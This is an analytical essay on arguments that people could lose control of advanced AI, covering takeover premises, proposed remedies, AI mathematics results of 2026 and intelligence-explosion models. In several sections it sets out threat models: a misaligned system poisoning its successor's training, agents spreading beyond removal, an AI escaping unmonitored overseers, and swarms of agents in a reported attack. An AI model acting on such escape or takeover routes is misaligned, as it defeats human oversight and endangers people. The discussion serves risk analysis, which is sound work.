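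Chan's 21 co-authors on the paper include Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Their version of the argument relies on the second premise. As AI takes over AI research, people lose the opportunity to spot problems and eventually the expertise to do so, and a misaligned system could "poison" the training of its successor. Chan and colleagues don't claim this is probable. They note that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does in general, and that it could also speed up safety research.

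Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, is most confident about the first two premises. In an essay posted on X on 22 November 2026, he wrote that superintelligence is "arriving". According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he thinks developers have probably solved the scientific problems of making AI more capable, and that what remains is specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

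Much of Wang's confidence comes from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. A mathematician at Anthropic had announced the proof two days earlier, after working with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians reportedly think it is almost certainly valid. Wang argues that AI research is far less demanding than proving the hypothesis, so AI will automate it. This inference is shaky because a mathematician can make a lot of progress just by thinking, while AI researchers have to run experiments on expensive chips, and Wang himself lists experimentation among the things that are missing.

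TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his version of the fourth premise, that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". That wording makes the premise nearly true by definition, since controlling a process means constraining it. It is harder to say which constraints would be enough to keep people in control.

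### What they would do about it

Each remedy is meant to make one of the premises false. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, so that the system in the first premise never exists. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, makes a similar proposal in a social media post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams. He calls for an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a negotiated deal with China.

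Amodei mainly addresses the second premise, by proposing to slow progress so that safety research can catch up. His September plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators get permanent, employee-like access to each company. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, for which he says the American government may have to waive competition law. Third, governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed only to the first step. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, points out that this step doesn't slow any training, though OpenAI made the same commitment within hours.

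In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build it safely. He dislikes talk of a fixed probability of disaster because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers work. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asks for too little given how large a danger he describes.

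Russell's uncertain machines and Hinton's proposal to build "maternal instincts" into AI are both aimed at the third premise. Hinton's proposal, which the Taiwanese site TechNews reported in June, is meant to make AI care about people even after it surpasses them. For the fourth premise, Hinton has joined 400 scientists who want a global body to contain AI, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Chan and colleagues would start by making companies report how much of their research AI already does, because governments need to know about a change before they can respond to it.

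Wang differs from the others. He says society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that the industry must leave its "default path", but Fithian noticed that he never says Meta will slow down or that governments should make it. In a follow-up post, printed in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang points to Mark Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers instead of self-improvement. If any laboratories did this, it would at least slow AI development.

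### Hinton's copying argument

Another reason Hinton expects machines to overtake us is that identical copies of a digital system can share what they learn by directly sharing changes to their weights. People can pass on what they learn only by talking or writing, which is slow and loses a great deal. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a critical article from South Korea, quotes his comparison with 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it".

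In his interview with Cerf, Jordan restates the argument in four steps: we have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, we can copy the result as often as we like, we can combine what the copies learn, and this produces a kind of exponential growth that ends in superintelligence. He says none of the steps is credible, but he doesn't explain what is wrong with any of them.

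The step about the brain is doubtful, but the argument doesn't need it. OhmyNews reports that Hinton now prefers the term "digital intelligence", which doesn't imply any likeness to human intelligence. Copies of a model can share weights because they are digital, whether or not the model works like a brain.

The argument's most secure step is the claim that AI can be copied. A model's weights are a file, and developers run many copies of it every day. OhmyNews objects that the copies never compute exactly the same thing, because chips round numbers differently and random choices vary. This is true, but it doesn't weaken the argument, since the copies only need to have similar abilities. Hardware limits how many copies can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reaches expert level at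 today's running costs.

Pooling is how developers already train large models. Many copies each work through a different share of the data, and each calculates how it would change every weight. The training program then applies the average to all of them:

Δw = (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n.

Training averages the updates from different copies of a model at every step. If the update computed from one copy's data would raise a weight by 3 units and the update from another's would lower it by 1, both copies raise it by 1. This answers OhmyNews's question about how anyone could reconcile contradictory updates.

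The article is right, though, that copies of today's models don't automatically share discoveries. Their weights stay fixed during use, so one copy's discovery reaches the others only if developers train it into a later version.

Copies can still share information by sending one another messages. According to Franzen, roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, shared discoveries and divided up the work. None of their weights changed. They passed on information by communicating, as people do, but much faster.

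Jordan's doubts are most justified about the last step. Copying gives a one-off increase in numbers, and pooling gives a system that knows more than any one person, but neither produces exponential growth. Ten thousand copies may also all make the same mistake, and Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the reasons extra researchers help less and less. Growth would keep accelerating only if each generation improved the next by enough to outweigh such losses, and copying doesn't guarantee that.

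A less dramatic worry than superintelligence remains. AI that only matched human experts could still outnumber them, work faster and coordinate well. This supports the fourth premise more than the first, because people would have to oversee all of that AI.

### A chain or several paths

If each premise is only somewhat likely, how likely is the conclusion? The simplest method is to treat the argument as a chain and multiply. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people can build such AI, a 50% chance that it then arrives within twenty years, a 40% chance that it pursues something its developers didn't intend, and a 30% chance that people fail to stop it. The total is

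0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 5%.

Such a chain is easy to get wrong. Each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives the last step 30% may be picturing today's agents, when the question is about a misaligned system that outperforms people at most important tasks. If the right estimate for that system is 70%, the total rises to 11%. An author can also lower the total by splitting the argument into more steps. Even if an estimate of 80% looks reasonable for each step, ten such steps multiply to about 11%.

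A chain also counts only one way of losing control. Keep the first two numbers, which give a 40% chance that such AI arrives in time. If it does, the sudden takeover in the example has a chance of 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Now add a 10% chance that rogue agents spread until nobody can remove them, and a 15% chance of gradual surrender. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

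0.4 × (1 − 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 13%,

nearly three times the original 5%. But they probably aren't independent, because careless companies and weak governments would make all of them likelier. In the extreme case, where the rarer disasters happen only in worlds that also suffer the commonest, the total is 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%. So the same opinions about each path can yield anything from 6% to 13%, depending on how much the paths overlap.

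A safeguard can also work against several paths at once. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expects that other, equally powerful AI systems on our side would help people fight back. That would lower every number in the example, but by less if the defenders were copies of the attacker or came from similar training, since they might share its faults.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers only a fast takeover, within a couple of weeks at most. All five of his conditions must hold for this to happen. A superintelligent agent must exist, it must already know enough or learn it quickly, it must quickly turn that knowledge into control, its knowledge and control together must be enough for a catastrophe, and it must misuse them immediately. Luuk describes three ways these conditions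 might be met. In the first, a system capable of catastrophe already exists and only a narrow permission check protects it. In the second, everything decisive is digital, so trial and error is fast. The third requires new physical inventions, and Luuk thinks it fails because experiments take time.

Luuk supports this with simulations in which an agent searches for useful discoveries. Even an agent that always picked the best available experiment needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk had set each physical test to take 100 times as long, so that assumption produced most of the gap. The simulation still illustrates why choosing experiments more cleverly can't make each of them run faster. If he is right, the missing "experimentation" that Wang mentions would rule out some sudden takeovers, but not the digital route or a slower loss of control.

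Amodei lists several ways a model might go wrong, so the third premise, too, could be true in more than one way. He says the worry doesn't depend on one specific story. This makes his position hard to refute, because a sceptic who shows that models don't seek power has dealt with only one of the possibilities. It also makes the position hard to test, since an unspecified failure has no specific warning sign. To defeat the argument for a sudden takeover, a sceptic needs to refute only one of the three essential premises, but in all its forms. For example, it would be enough to show that people could always switch the systems off, whatever goals those systems had.

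## Can machines surpass human intelligence?

The argument that people could lose control of AI assumes that they can build AI that outperforms them at most strategically important tasks. Some sceptics object that "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning, so it can't describe any machine. Others think the phrase has a meaning but that language models will never fit it. The mathematics that AI systems produced in the second half of 2026 is relevant to both objections.

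### The missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the first objection in *The AI Cargo Cult* (*Wired*, 2017), which compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish rank below reptiles and reptiles below us. That ladder is a myth, because every living species has come through the same three billion years of evolution. Kelly thinks intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, mixed differently in each species. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla can't be ranked by intelligence, because there is no single measure of it. Riemer and Peter add that human intelligence can't be separated from having a body with needs, which a language model lacks.

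A little arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose we score two minds on n separate abilities and call one more intelligent only if it wins on all of them. If the abilities are independent and each mind has an even chance of winning each one, the chance that either wins outright is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ,

which for ten abilities is 1 in 512. Most pairs of minds would have no order at all. In people the abilities aren't independent, since someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, so a single score is fairly informative. It is less informative about a machine, whose strengths needn't come in the human combination.

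Kelly also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do as well as specialised ones. Recent AI advances in mathematics have weakened this argument. Castelvecchi reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (*Nature*, May 2026) that many of them came from general-purpose language models with no special mathematical training. Kelly's more modest claim, that no single machine beats an average person at everything, is still true.

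People who fear losing control of AI can accept nearly all of this. The rules of a contest determine which abilities count, and a chess program beats the world champion no matter how we define intelligence. Likewise, the first premise only requires comparing machines with humans on each strategically important task, such as planning, persuasion, programming or research.

Suppose a system can prove theorems that no mathematician can prove, but breaks a glass whenever it tries to clear a table. Riemer and Peter seem to be right that questions like whether it is more intelligent than a waiter have no answer. Its clumsiness hardly affects whether it could break out of its own data centre, but would matter afterwards, because somebody has to replace failed disks and repair power lines. A system that can't do this must pay people to do it, or trick or threaten them into it. Physical weakness is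 therefore a real obstacle to a takeover in which the system no longer relies on people. It is much less of an obstacle to a botnet, and none to a gradual surrender in which people go on doing the manual work.

The objection also counts against some of the fears about AI. If abilities don't rise together, brilliance at mathematics is weak evidence of skill at persuasion or long-range planning. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, relays a remark by Yudkowsky that the Riemann Hypothesis was, for decades, the problem people most often named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Treating a proof of it as that sign assumes that abilities largely do rise together.

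### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, but not by reading. He supports this with a comparison between the text that trains a language model and what a small child sees. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức gives his figures. A large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which developers cut text, and each token takes up about 3 bytes:

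20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes.

A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun argued at a conference in Paris in July that by the age of four a child has taken in about twice as much data through its eyes as a leading model has through text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The child learns how space works, how objects behave and what causes what by seeing and handling things, and LeCun concludes that adding more text won't give a machine that knowledge.

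LeCun's alternative is the world model. A robot about to move a full glass could use one to predict the results of several movements, reject the ones that end in a spill, and carry out the best of the rest. His designs predict an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel, because most visual detail, such as the exact motion of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and useless.

The size of the gap between the child and the model depends heavily on assumptions about the optic nerve. The data scientist Tho Le recorded an earlier version of the comparison in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025). It gave the model only 10 trillion tokens and assumed the child's eyes delivered 20 megabytes a second, which put the child 50 times ahead. Halving the text and multiplying the visual rate by ten accounts for most of the difference between "twice" and "50 times".

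Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information, because what a child sees in one second is almost the same as what it saw the second before. If, to use invented figures, the visual data could be compressed fifty-fold and the text four-fold without losing anything useful, the child would have 2.3 terabytes and the model 15, and the comparison would favour the model. LeCun replies, as Le also records, that this kind of learning needs redundancy, since a system that trains by predicting hidden parts of its data from the visible parts can learn only where the parts are related. That is a good explanation of why video is useful, but it is no longer an argument based on the number of bytes. LeCun's own designs also throw most of the detail away, which suggests that most of the 115 terabytes doesn't matter.

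People born blind are harder for him to explain. They receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up to understand space, objects and causes, and to reason as well as anyone else. Vision on that scale can't be necessary for human intelligence. This doesn't refute his broader view, because blind children still touch, move, listen and notice what follows from their own actions. Their development suggests that acting on the world matters more than the volume of data.

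A related argument compares only the number of words that children and models learn from. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day would reach about 105 million words by the age of four, a figure it calls ludicrously high. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has learned from more than 100,000 times as many words. The child's other senses may make up the difference, as LeCun believes, or evolution may have given the brain a head start or a better way of learning. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and world models would fix only the lack of sensory data.

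These comparisons are fairly good evidence that language models learn very differently from children, and less efficiently. But an inefficient learner can still become highly skilled if given enough data, so the comparisons don't establish a limit on what language models can do with text, code and mathematics.

### Do language models only repeat what people know?

If LeCun is right that today's systems only reproduce existing knowledge, they face such a ceiling. He makes an exception for mathematics and software. A plausible reason is that a program can check answers in both fields automatically, so training can reward solutions that nobody has written before, and the model isn't restricted to imitating its training text. If this explanation is right, the exception should extend to any field with an easy and reliable test of success, such as breaking into computers, where the attacker either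 gets in or doesn't. Diplomacy and long-range strategy lack such a test because results come late and their causes are hard to identify.

Not long ago, the claim described AI mathematics reasonably well. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team's test of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes and tests algorithms, on 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. In May, Castelvecchi still found that AI systems were "mostly rehashing" techniques from the literature, though he called their progress astoundingly fast.

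ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to make rehashing useless. It consists of small puzzles that resemble simple video games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

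The two September scores come from the same day and differ because of the harness, the program that shows the model each scene and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness works the same way for every company's model, so 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing models or tracking progress. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. This matters a great deal in a long game because a model with fixed weights can use a discovery from fifty moves ago only if the discovery is still in its context. The higher score is arguably more relevant for judging danger, since a company or a criminal would equip a model as well as possible. Neither score shows that Astra is an AGI, and the foundation doesn't claim that it is. Developers also knew by September what kind of puzzle to expect, which they hadn't known in March.

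Scores also rose quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when Epoch released them in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. But such errors can't explain most of the increase.

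### The mathematics claims of autumn 2026

Unlike benchmark problems, the Riemann Hypothesis had no known answer. It is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed.

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American wrote that the problem was "no closer to being solved" than a week before. Mathematicians soon worked with the new bound. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a different proof of the two-thirds result, which Lamzouri gave in September.

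Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalisation of it. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, with no readable argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that every step in such code follows from basic axioms. The kernel isn't a language model and doesn't guess. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

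Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so it would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. In this case the risk is small, because Lean users had written down the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone could prove it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how they put the word "sorry" in place of the missing proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had verified the code himself and knew of at least three other verifications.

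The proof is now very unlikely to be wrong. Mathematicians don't yet fully understand it, but five days after the announcement a team at Anthropic released a version of only 76,000 lines, which should help. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules, which its president says date from "a pre-AI era", require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

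The Navier–Stokes problem, which also carries a million-dollar prize, is less settled. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. By late November mathematicians were saying that the proof appeared correct but nobody had fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

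*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code and identifies a step where they differ. The written proof uses a bound involving the fluid's pressure, but the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The theorem may still be true, and the code may still prove it. But Lean's check doesn't cover that step of the written proof, so people have to check it themselves.

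On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several that outsiders have since confirmed with their own Lean proofs. One is the result that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 11/12, a weaker statement than the Riemann Hypothesis. But CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* notes that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs had problems in their statements or assumptions. Google's agents posted six papers in November, and Bauschard, who is otherwise an enthusiast, says no outside expert had checked any of them by the end of the month.

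The Riemann proof alone refutes the claim that language models can only repeat known results. It is less clear how much of the proof was new in a deeper sense. Alpöge chose the direction, and he says Claude contributed a key idea about how long one chain of steps in the argument should be, then "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse." The size of the code doesn't show whether the mathematics was new. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude also produced some 14 million lines of Lean in eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a human proof.

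### Proofs and new ideas

Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on the equations of physics, wrote before the Riemann announcement that such results would not show machines overtaking mathematicians. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts. Abel proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Few people now read Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman asks what score a machine could have maximised to arrive at calculus or general relativity. He also thinks OpenAI's flows are "highly unphysical" and teach us little about real fluids.

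Klainerman is right that a proof of an existing conjecture, however hard, is not a new theory. His explanation of the gap is less convincing. He says models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them. That describes the first stage of training, but in later stages developers reward a model's own attempts at problems, which can include dead ends. The gap also may not last. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls that forecast irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. That is a reason not to voice the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast false.

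No benchmark can settle the underlying disagreement. Klainerman doubts that taste, intuition and free will reduce to calculation, and he believes reality extends beyond the physical world. Someone who thinks the brain is a physical system, and that a computer could in principle do whatever it does, will see no permanent barrier. Kelly's position is in between. He accepts that any computer can imitate any other given unlimited time and memory, but says real machines have neither, so silicon minds will think differently from ours. Those minds could still be better than ours at the tasks that matter for control, and Kelly expects them to exceed us in many dimensions.

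Inventing a new branch of mathematics isn't one of those tasks. Hardly anyone has done it, and people have seized power, robbed banks and broken into computers without it. Klainerman's standard is more relevant to the intelligence explosion, which might stall if AI research keeps needing new concepts that only people supply.

### What AI systems still do badly

AI systems still don't learn permanently from experience, because their weights are fixed. Riemer and Peter point out that even the goal has to be stored outside the model, and the surrounding program has to feed it back in at every step. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that managing the context well can partly make up for this within a single task, but it can't give a system the lasting skill that a person gains from a year at work.

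They are also unreliable, and the success in mathematics partly hides it. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. It completes a hundred steps without an error with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If a checker catches every error and the agent can retry each failed step once, only one step in 10,000 fails for good, and the chance of finishing rises to 99%. Lean is such a checker, and the tests that programmers write for their code are a rougher one. A robot that drops a glass can't retry. An agent trying to escape its overseers may not get a second try either, if they notice the first failure. If nobody were watching, it could try as often as it liked, so this weakness protects people only as long as they monitor the systems and act on what they see.

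Physical skill is probably where machines are furthest behind. Robots still can't match the ten-year-old in LeCun's example, who can clear a table in an unfamiliar house, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't show that they soon will. World models may change this, or they may prove as hard to build as earlier approaches to robotics. Until robots improve, an AI system could not do without people, because it would need them for physical work.

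## Can AI improve itself without limit?

Research on AI software requires almost no physical work, so AI systems wouldn't need dexterous robots to do it. That makes it the natural place for Good's intelligence explosion to begin.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good began with a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity, and so could design a better machine. Its successor could do the same, and so could every machine after that.

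Good assumed more about the first machine than the argument requires. A machine that outdid people only at AI research could start the process, even if it was bad at everything else. But the argument also has to assume that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and its successors gain 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, every machine designs a better one but none ever reaches 200.

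The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a stricter form in 2010. A critic who heard him present it listed the premises on the website of the ethics institute IEET:

1. There will soon be AI, meaning machines of human-level intelligence.
2. Soon after that there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

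Chalmers's argument concludes that there will be AI++. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (David Thorstad, 2024) quotes his standard for AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing gets in the way. This proviso makes the argument harder to refute but less informative. If a chip shortage counts as a defeater, for instance, we can't use the argument to predict whether a chip shortage will prevent superintelligence.

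Jesse Prinz (2012), another philosopher, describes the support for the third premise as a simple induction, in which we can expect a system at any level of intelligence to lead eventually to one a level higher. This induction relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a more intelligent system is proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 73 rounds are enough for a thousandfold increase. The thesis leaves open how long a round takes. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in a special journal issue concentrated on it.

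### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad, who teaches philosophy at Vanderbilt University, has since directed his criticism mainly at the predicted growth in intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach ours, but he doubts that their intelligence will then grow by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Thorstad thinks that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs correspondingly strong evidence.

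His warning example is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion by the end of the century.

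Thorstad expects AI research to slow down as other research has, because people find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research behind them became eighteen times less productive, so the industry had to hugely increase its research staff and spending to keep up.

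Thorstad also questions whether better hardware makes machines proportionally more intelligent. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom supports his fast-growth model partly with past improvements in hardware and software. But doubling every two years for fifty years gives a factor of 2²⁵, or about 33 million. Thorstad asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for machines to be 33 million times more intelligent than they were fifty years ago.

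Another of his objections is that research has bottlenecks, because a process with several essential steps can't go much faster than the steps that nobody manages to speed up. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project a hundred times faster, while the other 10% takes as long as before. The project as a whole speeds up by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9 times,

and even infinitely fast AI would only raise this to ten.

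These are good reasons to doubt an endless explosion, but falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration, and Thorstad doesn't treat it as decisive. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers. If AI systems did the research, each software improvement would add researchers without requiring more chips. Whether progress speeds up then depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

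### Returns to research

Economists describe this balance with a number called the returns to research, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and twice as many researchers do twice as much work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. So each doubling takes

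2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, the factor is 0.89. If r is 0.7, it is 1.35. With a first doubling of 12 months, the doublings take this many months:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
| 3rd | 9.5 | 12 | 21.7 |
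| 5th | 7.6 | 12 | 39.4 |
| 10th | 4.2 | 12 | 174 |

With r = 0.7, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes more than fourteen years. With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only 12 / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 110 months, or about nine years. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether progress slows down or, on paper, becomes infinite.

Published estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used the history of three subfields of AI to produce central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

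The measurements behind these estimates are also rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. The companies' computing power also grew fast in those years, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one.

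Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the central estimates still held after full automation. In their model, which is a little more flexible than the one above, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a recent doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months.

On average, the estimates in this calculation imply that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which looks odd because economists usually assume that extra researchers get in one another's way. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. So the result depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on how much extra researchers speed up progress.

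To show how much the uncertainty matters for dates, Li and colleagues assume a spread of values for r that matches the first of the three intervals. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases the model typically reaches infinity in about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 produce enormously long delays. Li and colleagues say that these numbers are not forecasts.

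### Sixty years without an explosion

A more direct objection is that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reviewed the record up to November 2025 and found no system that had kept improving itself without human direction. He reports that every such experiment brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people, not models, invented all the major new designs of 2023 to 2025. He adds that performance has risen smoothly and predictably with computing power, with no sudden upturn.

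El Louadi is right that there had been no explosion, and Chan and colleagues agree that AI had not yet made research productive enough to start one. But Good predicted an explosion only once machines could design machines better than people can. For most of those sixty years no computer could do AI research, so the lack of an explosion is weak evidence about what happens once computers can. The next section examines more informative evidence from the recent period in which AI systems have done a growing share of the work.

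El Louadi's other evidence is that progress keeps getting more expensive. Annual spending on AI research rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He argues that if an explosion were under way, each improvement should cost less than the one before. This is fair evidence that no explosion was under way, but weak evidence about what happens after full automation, because the r model predicts rising costs while people still do the research, whether r is 0.7 or 1.9.

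The exam scores are also misleading because they cannot go above 100%. In an invented example, a model that improves from 40% to 56.1% eliminates 27% of its errors, while one that improves from 88% to 91.6% eliminates 30%, even though it gains fewer points.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter rounds

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models like the one above treat self-improvement as continuous, as though every small advance helped the researchers at once. In practice improvement comes in rounds. Somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can start work on its successor. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

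- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number;
- the gains in capability from all the rounds add up to infinity.

An example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, meets both. In 1985 he imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose they need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on computers twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on:

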